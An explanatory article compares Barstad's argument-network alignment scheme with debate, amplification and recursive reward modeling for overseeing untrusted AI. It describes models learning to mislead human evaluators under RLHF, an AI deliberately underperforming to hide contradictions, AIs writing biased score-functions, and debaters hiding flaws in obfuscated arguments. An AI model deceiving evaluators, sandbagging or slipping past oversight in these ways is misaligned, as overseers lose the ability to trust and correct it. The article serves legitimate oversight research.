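# Tor Økland Barstad's alignment proposals compared with debate, amplification and other scalable oversight work

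## The problem of judging AI work, and the earlier proposals Barstad starts from

Tor Økland Barstad is an independent writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Barstad writes about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and mostly considers the case where someone has built a very powerful AI that nobody has good reason to trust, and people want its help in building one they can trust. Barstad's main proposal is to have AIs write arguments in small steps and to rate each argument by predicting how people would judge the steps. It most closely resembles proposals for scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three such proposals in 2018: debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward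 modeling.

### Where human feedback runs out

A common way to train a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. The human ratings are the only check on whether outputs are true, so the method depends on the raters' ability to recognise good work.

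People can often judge an AI's work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out that people can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and can judge others that they could not perform, such as a simulated robot's backflip. On harder tasks, a person may read an answer and its explanation and still miss the flaw. Waiting for the results is seldom practical. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where each data point about long-term results takes ten years to arrive. Developers therefore use a quicker measure, such as whether the answer persuades a rater, and training then pushes the model towards persuasive answers.

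Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, to write programs and to answer questions about a long passage, arguing for the chosen answer. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In programming, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on programming. The models had learned to look right by cherry-picking or inventing supporting evidence, and by writing faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests.

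The conditions favoured the models. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in that time, and ten minutes for a program. The programming reward was also crude, since any program that passed the two simplest tests received it. The researchers chose this rule to mimic the few simple tests that their evaluators tended to write. With more time, people would surely have caught more errors. But a person checking work from a much stronger system may be in the same position however much time they have, and the 2018 proposals are attempts to help that person.

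### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed training AIs through debate. Two AIs receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum. Both sides can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

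The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge weighs only one new point at each turn and never sees the full list of considerations about beaches, prices and weather. If both players are strong, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they could have followed, just as an amateur can learn something about which opening was better from one game between two Go masters.

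Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require. They replace the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Alone, $H$ can settle the problems in the class P. If one AI shows $H$ a proposed answer $x$ to check, the pair can settle problems of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which make up the class NP. A standard example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, because the search can take exponentially long but checking a finished route is quick. If an opponent may reply with any objection $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, and every further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the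 question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. A range of $2^n$ numbers takes about $n$ rounds. The judge does some addition and subtraction and one primality test, and Alice can win only if her original total was true.

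The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original framework also assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The paper introduces protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many.

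The 2018 paper's one measured experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier, trained in advance to name a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit, the other committed to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better, and was right for 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible false labels, and counted the judge as right about an image only if it picked the true digit in all nine.

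This result may not carry over to arguments between machines and people. The judge's accuracy depended a good deal on the liar's commitment to one answer, and with six pixels it was only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, and both chose their moves by searching through possible continuations with full access to the judge. So in this game an honest selection of evidence usually beat a dishonest one, but all the evidence was true, which can't be guaranteed when debaters argue in words. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might stick with what they already believed, or fail to follow a dispute that came down to unfamiliar concepts. Seven years later Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, still had to treat the step from playing the game well to being mostly honest as a claim in need of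 support.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues' proposal, iterated amplification, relies on cooperation rather than conflict. It builds a training signal from factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small parts that people or models can answer separately. A person, $H$, receives a question that is too hard to answer directly. $H$ thinks of a subquestion that would help, and a copy of the current model, $X$, answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ combines the results into an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for this team of one person and several copies of the model.

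$X$ then learns to give, in one go, the answers that the team reached by working together, a step that later writers call distillation. The improved $X$ replaces the old copies in the team, the team can handle somewhat harder questions, and the loop repeats. At first $X$ answers at random, so the person can rely only on their own knowledge. Once $X$ has learned the easy answers, the person can combine them to answer slightly harder questions. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the results, and it generates the training data for $X$.

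Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, $X$ had to work out where a given item would end up after a shuffle of up to 64 items was repeated many times. Repeating a shuffle $2k$ times is the same as repeating it $k$ times and then $k$ times more, so the puzzle splits into two easier ones. $X$ learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

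No person took part, however. A hand-written program split up the puzzles, which were already known to be splittable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. Their reason for thinking people can is that the team only has to do a little better than a single copy of the model, however slowly or wastefully, since even a 10% improvement gives $X$ something to learn from. They also point to human organisations, which often outperform any one of their members. This won't persuade someone who thinks most hard problems are solved by a single insight from one person, and an experiment on puzzles designed to be split can't settle the disagreement.

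Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better. In the idealised theory both reach PSPACE, debate through long adversarial games and amplification through deep recursion. In practice they differ in who chooses the next question. In amplification a person does, or a model that imitates one, while in debate an opponent looks for the weakest point and may find one that no person would have thought to ask about.

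### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) keeps the reward model of ordinary human feedback and gives the raters AI assistants. The first agent, $A_1$, learns tasks that people can evaluate alone. $A_1$ then helps people evaluate the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$, and those evaluations supply the reward from which $A_2$ learns. In general, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps to train agent $A_k$. The assistant might summarize a large amount of data, provide extra background, or answer a subproblem that the person has separated from the main task.

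Leike and colleagues' main example is an AI that learns to write fantasy novels. Rating its work is slow and expensive because someone has to read each book to the end. AI assistants could extract the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the grammar and comment on the prose. Each job is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the assistants in the ordinary way. Leike and colleagues sketch the same arrangement for an AI that runs experiments and writes research papers, with a second AI as peer reviewer.

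The chain can move to harder tasks only if evaluating a piece of work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assume this holds for many tasks but concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no answers, which can be as hard to check as to find. They expect evaluation to be easier again if the user also demands an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to assess than to write. The later experiment by Wen and colleagues casts doubt on that remedy. Each answer in their two-choice reading task came with an argument, yet RLHF made the arguments for wrong answers more convincing, so demanding explanations helps only if people judge them well.

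The chain itself creates two further difficulties. If the assistants overlook some aspect of the work, the new agent is free to push that aspect in any direction. Mistakes may also build up, since a slightly wrong $A_1$ could produce a worse $A_2$, and so on up the chain. Leike and colleagues hoped that assistants could criticise one another's coverage and that training could damp small errors. If errors stay within bounds, trust could pass from each agent to the next, as in a proof by induction. They left open whether errors do stay within bounds and described the proposal as a research direction whose success was not guaranteed. They also regarded it as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation.

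### Barstad's series

All three proposals shape an AI step by step during its training, starting while people can still follow what it does. In *AGI-assisted Alignment*, a series of LessWrong posts that started in June 2022, Barstad begins later, asking whether people could start with an unaligned superintelligent AGI and end up with an aligned one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A superintelligent one would far exceed them.) Barstad gives two reasons to study the question. The work could serve as a contingency plan in case the first superintelligent AGI arrives before anyone has solved alignment, and even developers who believe they have solved it might want further layers of protection that they could add quickly.

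Barstad wrote the first post, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, as a conversation with a sceptical imaginary friend, and it soon raises an extreme form of the judging problem. If someone asked a superintelligence for the source code of an aligned AGI, written so that people could verify it as easily as possible, the reply would look helpful even if the system had quite different aims, because it would be very good at predicting what looks right to the person asking. One commenter doubted this, suggesting that alignment might be so far from solved that nothing would look helpful, or that the only thing that did would be completely wrong. Barstad answered that developers would keep adjusting a system until people could no longer see its faults, and agreed that a convincing wrong answer was a major worry and one of the main things the series was meant to address. In a note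 from March 2023, Barstad wrote that trusting arguments because they seem good to people is like making a watertight basket and never filling it with water.

Barstad's approach relies on some requests being much harder to fake than others. For example, a proof of a mathematical conjecture is hard to fake, while general advice is easy. People could therefore confine the AI, ask it mainly for things that are hard to fake, and use the results to check its answers to a wider range of requests. Much of what they ask for would be narrow programs that people can inspect and test. In the second post of the series, published in July 2022, Barstad calls such a program a Specialized Transparent Verifiable Program (STV). The plan assumes that the confinement holds and that the developers know what they have built. Barstad presents it as an outline without watertight arguments, hopes that it could bring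 the risk to well below 50%, and says that the best outcome would be a first superintelligence that is aligned from the start.

Barstad had followed superintelligence as a hobby since 2009 and alignment since 2014, and was careful about claiming originality. Under the heading "Are any of the ideas in this series new?" the opening post lists earlier writings that Barstad considered relevant. Barstad wrote that some had influenced the series and some overlapped with it, but did not say which were which. The list names Paul Christiano "and others" for iterated amplification and debate in a single sentence. It also names Eric Drexler, who has written at length on AI systems that do not behave like agents. He is listed for the idea of building general capability out of narrower, constrained services, which is close in spirit to the STVs.

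Steve Omohundro's entry is "Safe-AI Scaffolding", a plan to build a sequence of provably safe systems, using each to construct more powerful successors. Omohundro compares this to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until it can stand alone. Barstad describes him as a fellow enthusiast for proofs and verifiability. Barstad also quotes a passage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on oracles, AIs that only answer questions. Bostrom suggests asking an oracle questions with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. He also suggests showing it a supposedly safe AI design and asking it to describe any significant flaw in twenty words or less.

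The list also names Stuart Armstrong, for low-bandwidth oracles, which limit how much the AI can communicate. When a reader, John Maxwell, pointed out the resemblance in a comment, Barstad replied that there was definitely overlap but that Armstrong's idea was new to Barstad, as far as Barstad could remember. For Christiano, Drexler, Omohundro and Bostrom, the list shows only that Barstad knew of their work and thought it relevant, not which parts of the series, if any, came from it.

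Recursive reward modeling is missing from the list. Barstad also doesn't mention it in *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, the post that sets out the scheme of step-by-step arguments and compares it with debate. Recursive reward modeling and Barstad's scheme both use AI systems that people have already checked to help them check the next ones, but Barstad did not make this comparison.

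## How Barstad's argument-networks are built, scored and tested

In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, an unfinished draft, Barstad explains the scheme by starting with a bad plan and fixing its problems in turn. The bad plan is to ask a superintelligence for mathematical proofs and have mathematicians check them. This lets an untrusted system communicate directly with people, and nobody knows how easily it could manipulate them. Barstad therefore replaces the mathematicians with programs that predict what they would say. Researchers have to check these predictions against real judgements, but a mathematician could take years to judge a long proof. So the AI must break the proof into steps that a person can judge in one sitting, preferably within half an hour. Researchers can then test the predictions one step at a time, and the programs can rate proofs that are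 too long for anyone to read.

### Nodes and templates

Barstad applies the same idea outside mathematics, for example to whether a program does what its description claims or whether an AI design has some safety property. The AI lays out its case as an argument-network, a set of linked nodes that each hold either an assumption or a single inference. An inference node contains a list of the assumptions it uses, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. Other nodes can use that conclusion as an assumption. Reviewers judge each node by itself and don't need to know what the whole argument is about. If the last node concludes that P equals NP, the reviewer judges only whether this follows from the listed assumptions.

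A strict version of the scheme would accept only nodes that fit one of a short list of templates. Barstad's toy example is a syllogism: $a$ belongs to category $F$, everything in $F$ also belongs to $G$, so $a$ belongs to $G$. Filling in Socrates, humans and mortals gives the argument that Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal. The AI chooses only the three names, so it cannot use a loaded phrase or skip a step. Barstad wants as few templates as possible, each useful in many fields, so that nobody can tailor one to a particular conclusion.

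### From predicted judgements to a score

For each node, separate systems predict how particular people would answer a set of questions. Some questions are about whether the person agrees and how sure they are. Barstad wants finer answers than yes or no, such as "I would expect to be wrong about this sort of thing at most once in a hundred times". Others, which Barstad calls meta-questions, are about the form of the argument, for example whether a node contains only one inference, or whether it lists every assumption it relies on.

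A score-function then combines the predictions into a rating for the whole network. Barstad gives no finished algorithm but describes what the function should take into account. Reviewers who are hard to fool should count for more. To find them, the prediction systems estimate how easily an AI could get each person to accept two contradictory claims, and discount anyone who resists only by always answering "I don't know". Even rare disagreement within this group can be a warning, for example if 1% of the hardest-to-fool reviewers reject a node when fewer than 0.1% of them reject most nodes.

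The shape of the network matters too, because small risks add up along a chain. In an example with invented numbers, a chain has 200 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, and errors are independent. The probability that all 200 steps hold is $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$, and for 2,000 steps it falls to about 0.14. If a second chain of 200 different steps leads to the same conclusion as the first 200-step chain, the probability that at least one of them holds is $1-(1-0.82)^2 \approx 0.97$.

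Much of this gain disappears if the chains overlap. If both start with the same 100 steps, the probability is only about 0.90. Two nodes can also contain the same mistake in different words, so a score-function has to estimate which errors tend to occur together. Barstad suggests doing this by simulation, removing nodes at random according to their estimated chances of being wrong and counting how often the conclusion still stands.

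### Wiggle room and reach

An AI rewarded for a high score has an incentive to include a misleading step whenever that raises the score. An experiment by Wen and colleagues appeared to show that ordinary human feedback has this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique, accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argues that faults in the experiment make its results a poor guide to how far models trained with standard RLHF act on that incentive. Barstad's scheme would measure the problem separately for each score-function by asking AIs to argue both for and against a claim and checking whether both arguments score well.

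In symbols, let $f$ be a score-function and $t$ the score above which people would trust a network. Then $f$ has wiggle room if, for some claim $x$, there is a network $N$ arguing for $x$ and a network $N'$ arguing for not-$x$ such that

$$f(N) \ge t \quad \text{and} \quad f(N') \ge t.$$

At least one of the two conclusions must be false, so a high score from $f$ can't be trusted. The test doesn't require anyone to know which conclusion is false.

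Barstad expects early attempts to do badly. For example, mathematicians might accept steps that together imply almost anything. People could then tighten the rules one at a time, for instance by accepting only steps that reviewers would be very confident about, and see whether contradictions became harder to construct. One rough measure is how many steps an AI needs to reach a contradiction. Barstad also suggests giving one AI's finished network to a second AI, which tries to extend it until it contains high-scoring nodes with contradictory conclusions.

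A function that scores every network zero has no wiggle room but is useless, so Barstad also considers reach, the range of claims that high-scoring networks can support or oppose. Formally, $x$ is within reach of $f$ if some network for $x$ or for not-$x$ scores at least $t$. Low wiggle room and wide reach conflict. For example, a ban on ambiguous terms would probably reduce wiggle room but put many everyday claims out of reach. Barstad thought that low wiggle room might be achievable in mathematics and computer science but hard to achieve elsewhere.

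Low wiggle room is necessary for a score-function to be trustworthy, but it is not sufficient, even with wide reach. Suppose a function gives high scores to arguments for a fixed list of favoured conclusions and low scores to everything else. If the list is consistent, the function has no wiggle room, but it can still be wrong about every item.

### Keeping favoured conclusions out

This gap matters because Barstad wants AIs to help design the score-functions. A superintelligence able to work out how to fool people could also work out when they are hard to fool. Barstad compares this to magicians setting rules for other magicians. Magic has countless tricks but far fewer underlying techniques, so a few well-chosen rules, such as a ban on cards, would prevent many tricks. The AIs that design score-functions would earn points for low wiggle room and wide reach. An AI with aims of its own could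 achieve low wiggle room by designing score-functions that favour the conclusions it wanted people to believe.

Barstad's remedies restrict what these AIs may write. A cap on the length of the code leaves little space for a list of favoured conclusions, or for a program capable of working out which side to favour. The systems that predict human answers are not part of the score-function and do not count towards the cap. People would also supply a function-builder, a tool that lets the AI assemble only certain kinds of function. A very strict function-builder would let the AI set only a few numbers in a function otherwise written by people.

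The questions put to the simulated reviewers also need limits. An AI that wanted people to believe that P equals NP could ask whether a node concludes the opposite, and subtract points if the predicted answer was yes. Barstad would either allow only questions from a list approved in advance, or let the AI suggest new ones and admit them based on how people are predicted to answer questions about them. For example, reviewers might be asked whether a suggested question seems aimed at one narrow topic.

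Barstad would also hide the topic from the score-function. The part that rates a node might receive only the name of its template and the predicted answers, not the node's text. The part that combines the ratings would receive only the shape of the network.

Barstad uses a program that calculates the area of a square to show how rewarding short code can discourage errors that tests would miss. Two AIs compete to write the program and earn points for accuracy and brevity, but people can test only squares with sides between 3.2 and 4.77. If one AI tried to convince people that a square with sides of 10 has an area of 43, no test would catch the error. But it would have to add a special case to its program, and its rival could win with shorter code that multiplies the side by itself.

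The argument works because the rule for the tested squares is also the right rule for the rest. Barstad admits that the principle sometimes fails and that a demand for short code could favour a program that fits only the tested cases. An example is a program that should give a number's distance from zero. If people test it only on positive numbers, the shortest program returns the number unchanged and is wrong for every negative one. Barstad proposes sometimes making the tested range smaller than it needs to be. If the answers outside the smaller range change, the programs were fitting the tests too closely. This check would reveal the fault in the example only if the full range included some negative numbers.

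Barstad adds a second-level test to check the restrictions themselves. Let $F$ be the set of score-functions that satisfy the restrictions and have low wiggle room. The AIs look for two functions $f$ and $g$ in $F$, and two networks, $N$ for some claim $x$ and $N'$ for not-$x$, such that $f(N) \ge t$ and $g(N') \ge t$. If they find them, at least one function gives a high score to a network for a false claim, even if each function is consistent by itself, so the restrictions have failed to exclude a biased function.

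### Does consistency track truth?

Barstad defended the scheme in the comments on John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), a post about the difficulty of delegating work that one does not understand. One commenter objected that a score-function could give no reward for contradictions and still not reward truth, and asked why restrictions on score-functions would help if the people writing them did not understand what they were doing. The commenter granted that a superintelligence might well know when humans are hard to fool, but asked how people could tell that it had stated the rules accurately.

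Barstad agreed with the first point and replied with an argument by elimination. If a score-function has low wiggle room, either it reliably picks out good human judgements, or it is itself intelligent and reasons its way to the conclusions it favours, or it has a bias written into it. Keeping the code short and the topics hidden is meant to make the last two impossible or at least difficult, which leaves the first. Barstad answered the point about confused people by saying that they could test their restrictions by trying many combinations, some stricter than others, and checking whether the resulting functions converged on the same conclusions. Barstad also pointed out that a bowl that leaks only on Sunday afternoons is usually harder to make than one that never leaks. Similarly, for the scheme to mislead people without any sign of trouble, nearly all the restrictions would have to fail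 in the same specific and improbable way.

This works well against a bias that an AI has planted, but much less well against a mistake that the reviewers share. Suppose the reviewers all accept that an AI which behaves well in every test will also behave well in use. A network that uses this premise to argue that a new design is safe could score highly, while one arguing the opposite would have to reject the premise and would score badly. The AIs would find no contradiction, and every permitted score-function would support the conclusion that the design was safe.

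Such a bias needs no extra code, because it comes from the predictions of human answers, which do not count towards the length limit. Correcting it would take extra code, so the length penalty would discourage the correction. Programs that rely on the same predictions would all share the bias.

Barstad's partial answer is that claims about the world are closely connected, so a false belief will often clash with something people can check. AIs could earn points for finding high-scoring networks whose conclusions fail a safe experiment or wrongly predict what a program will do. This should work well in mathematics, since an invalid rule of inference will often let a determined opponent derive a contradiction. But if a false belief is about how a new AI will act in situations that nobody can safely test, it may fit everything else people know. The commenter's objection is therefore strongest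 for the claims about AI designs that Barstad most wants to settle.

### Predicting the reviewers

The scheme also needs accurate predictions of human judgement, and Barstad proposes getting them from "Bayes-games", in which two AIs bet on the results of experiments, including how a given person will answer a question. Confident bets earn more if they are right, overconfidence is heavily penalised, and each AI can bet against predictions it thinks its rival has got wrong. Barstad does not specify a formula, but the standard logarithmic scoring rule has roughly this effect. An AI that gave 99% to one of two answers would lose 0.01 points if the person chose that answer and 4.6 points if they chose the other.

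In a more elaborate version, the AIs state general rules from which a computer can derive predictions. Each AI can then cross-examine the other about what its rules imply, and an AI loses a lot of points for a contradiction.

People would need predictions about text written by a superintelligence, but Barstad does not want to show them much of that text. Barstad estimated that about half of the thinking behind the proposals went into problems of this kind. Barstad suggests testing mostly on arguments written by humans, keeping the reviewers away from the internet and from the people who operate the AI, and trusting a prediction only if systems built in different ways agree on it, among other precautions. Barstad also relies on short code to keep the predictions trustworthy outside the tested range, so the weakness in the example of distances from zero applies here too.

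Testing would be laborious even if it were safe. In Barstad's example, a rejection rate of 1% is a warning and 0.1% is normal. Among 300 reviewers, a 1% rate means about three rejections, while a 0.1% rate would most likely produce none. Checking one such prediction for one node would therefore take hundreds of people, and if 300 reviewers each needed half an hour, that would be 150 hours of work. A system could predict most people's views well and still miss the rare disagreements that the score-function depends on.

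The scheme has no known implementation. Barstad wrote that it was meant for future systems and did not expect it to work well with those of the time. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* lists the scheme's prerequisites, which include roughly human-level AGI, successful confinement and systems that predict human evaluations.

### Will the AIs try their best?

The remaining requirement is an AI that tries to get the highest possible score on every request. Without it, a failed search for contradictions is little evidence that none exist, because the AI may have found one and not reported it. When the imaginary friend in Barstad's post asks how to ensure such effort, Barstad leaves the question "as an exercise to the reader". In the draft, Barstad writes that such systems would be trivial to obtain with unlimited ability at gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting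 a model to improve its score, but does not know how hard they would be to obtain in practice and under a deadline.

Barstad vaguely imagines searching for the AI systems that earn the most points, but concedes that the search could get stuck before it finds any that try earnestly on every request. A system that does so on nearly every request would not be enough, because a few exceptions could spoil the test.

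An AI with other aims could do its best on thousands of requests but deliberately underperform on the one where finding a contradiction would undermine a conclusion it wanted people to accept. Barstad's defence is competition, since a rival would earn points by revealing what the first AI had hidden. This works if at least one capable AI always does so. But if the competitors were trained similarly, they may all have the same reason to hide the contradiction, and the score-function would then appear to have no wiggle room.

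## How debate and factored cognition differ from argument-networks

In the abandoned draft *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad summarises the scheme for readers who know the older proposals. One summary describes it as a more complex form of debate that uses more computing power and has more robust ways to handle arguments too large for any one person. Another describes it as factored cognition in which people split up only the evaluation of AI-written "proofs", Barstad's term for unusually rigorous arguments. The AI divides the argument and people judge the pieces, whereas in iterated amplification a person decides how to divide a question. Barstad uses the older proposals there to explain the scheme and doesn't describe how the idea arose, though the title suggests it descends from both.

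### One exchange or a whole argument

Barstad compares the scheme with debate at more length in a comment under *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*. At the start, Barstad expresses doubt about having understood debate properly, compares the difficulty to recognising a tune someone else is humming, and asks for corrections.

In a debate, two AIs follow a single line of argument, and the judge never sees the lines they passed over. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats debate as a shortcut for a computation too large to run, which would write out every argument and counterargument and have a simulated judge consider every branch. An argument-network is much smaller than that full tree because it contains one case for one conclusion. The AI has to write out every step of that case, but a score-function rates each step, so the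 method doesn't need an opponent with the foresight to pick out the weak one.

The judge of a debate knows the question and follows the exchange. Irving and colleagues wanted debates to have few statements and the judge's opinion to be settled by the last one, and suggested checking this by asking for the judge's view during the debate. Barstad saw this approach as significantly different from argument-networks, whose reviewers would preferably not know the topic at all and where nobody would have to keep the whole argument in mind.

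This isolation can hide faults in how the pieces fit together. In the draft, Barstad admits that a concept may look sound in one node and prove leaky only when another node uses it, and suggests having adversarial AIs ask reviewers questions that draw on several nodes. Debate has the same weakness, because a dishonest debater can use an ambiguous term and choose its definition later, depending on what the opponent says. Researchers introduced cross-examination to penalise debaters for inconsistent claims, but UK AISI acknowledges that not every newer form of debate includes it.

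Another difference is that debate is a contest from start to finish, whereas the basic task in Barstad's scheme is to write the highest-scoring argument-network possible. Rival AIs come in afterwards, either to extend a finished network into a contradiction or to show that a score-function has wiggle room. In the second case, the AI challenges the rules for judging answers rather than another AI's answer.

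Debate and argument-networks can both use predictions of human judgments. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human judge and letting it decide most debates, in a passage that Barstad quotes. Barstad also wants to use predictions to 
choose the people and rules. If a system can predict how particular people would respond under particular rules, AIs can search for the combinations that are hardest to exploit. Barstad thought this could guard against human error more thoroughly than debate does.

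Barstad also saw some advantages in debate. It might need less computing power, though Barstad did not think this was guaranteed. It might work better for AIs around the human level, and its simplicity might make it easier to get working. Barstad thought argument-networks could give stronger assurance against trickery, if they can be made to work, and that they might handle more complex arguments. Barstad was mostly considering an AI that becomes superintelligent quickly, and supposed that debate's proponents had a different scenario in mind. Barstad did not rule out that both methods could be useful.

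### Does debate have a counterpart to wiggle room?

Barstad wrote of the wiggle-room test, "As far as I'm aware, Debate has no equivalent mechanism." This is true of the game itself, because the judge must choose between two answers, so contradictory answers can't both win. But researchers who study debate often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy shows how often a judge can be persuaded of something false.

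In 2024 Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and others ran both games with language models in every role. The debaters and consultants were mainly copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. Each question had two possible answers. Some questions were about an article that the judge could not see, some tested subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, and others combined text with images. Consultants had a 50% chance of being assigned the right answer.

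Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge, but it did worse than letting the judge read the article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave a small advantage or none. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, but the effect was weaker than in earlier experiments on a single reading task.

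The team also let the AI choose its side. Judges then believed a consultant about equally often whether it had chosen correctly or not. In debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. A reader's question later led the team to a bug in the analysis. In the corrected figures, the weaker judges were more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate. Consultancy can do well on this measure because a strong consultant that picks its own side is usually right, and so is a judge who believes it. However, that judge has little protection when the consultant is wrong.

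Results like these come close to measuring wiggle room. Suppose, with invented figures, that consultants persuade a judge on 90% of questions when they argue for the right answer and on 60% of the same questions when they argue for the wrong one. The judge would then accept both answers on at least half the questions ($0.9+0.6-1=0.5$). Barstad's claim is therefore too strong if it covers research on debate as well as the debate game itself.

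Consultancy experiments report averages, while Barstad wants AIs to search as hard as they can for a single contradiction. Experimenters also usually need to know the right answers, which the wiggle-room test does not require, and they don't use the results to choose among thousands of possible rules for judging, as Barstad would. Kenton's team also advised caution because the models were only prompted, not trained to win, and their earlier training for honesty may have handicapped the ones told to argue for a falsehood.

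### Flaws that nobody can find

Experiments with human debaters and judges revealed a more basic difficulty. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they fixed several faults in the rules but could not fix one that often let a dishonest debater build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and thought it might seriously limit both debate and iterated amplification.

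For example, let $N$ be the product of two different, very large primes. Both debaters can use quick tests to learn that $N$ is not prime, but these tests don't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater still claims that $N$ is prime and offers 100 subclaims, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. Together the ranges run from 2 to the square root of $N$. Only one range contains the smaller factor, so exactly one subclaim is false. The honest debater must choose one subclaim to attack and, without a practical way to find the factor, has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. In the prime-counting game that Irving and colleagues described, the honest player could always identify the false half, but only because the theory assumed that player had unlimited computation.

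Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to say which part is false. In the example, it could give every subclaim 99%. Nobody could do better without finding the factor, so the prover can't show that any one of these estimates is wrong. Together, though, the estimates imply that about one of the 100 subclaims is false, and the argument needs all of them to be true.

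The technical idea is computational indistinguishability, which means the estimator's probabilities don't have to match the truth as long as a prover with limited computing power can't tell the difference. If there are $q$ subclaims and the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most $1/q^2$.

The method requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the final answer. An honest argument that depends on all of 100 true subclaims may fail this condition, since a 1% doubt about each could overturn it, but an argument that still holds without a few of its subclaims can pass. When a question is unstable, the protocol gives no answer, which UK AISI regards as safe but useless. In Barstad's terms, the protocol gives up some reach to avoid being fooled. One commenter admired the formal work but thought it should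 not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Another said a suitable estimator might exist in theory but still be too hard to obtain in practice.

Barstad's scheme would block the simple form of the argument about $N$. A sensible reviewer, asked whether $N$ has a factor in some enormous range, would answer "I don't know". The AI would then have to argue for each range separately, and a complete argument that checked the numbers one by one would be too long for any computer to store. Because the score-function rates the whole network, the AI can't leave the false part in a branch that nobody checks. But requiring the whole network also excludes true claims whose full arguments are too long, and debate was designed partly to handle such claims.

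The problem returns if each step looks plausible by itself. If reviewers are 99% sure of each of 100 steps, a score-function that treats the errors as independent gives the chain a probability of about 0.37, so it plays roughly the same role as the estimator. Barstad's preference for conclusions supported by several separate paths also resembles the stability condition. However, a prover gains by exposing the estimator's bad estimates, whereas a score-function relies on predictions of how sure the reviewers are. If they are 99.99% sure of every step, the chain gets a probability of about 0.99 and the false step goes undetected.

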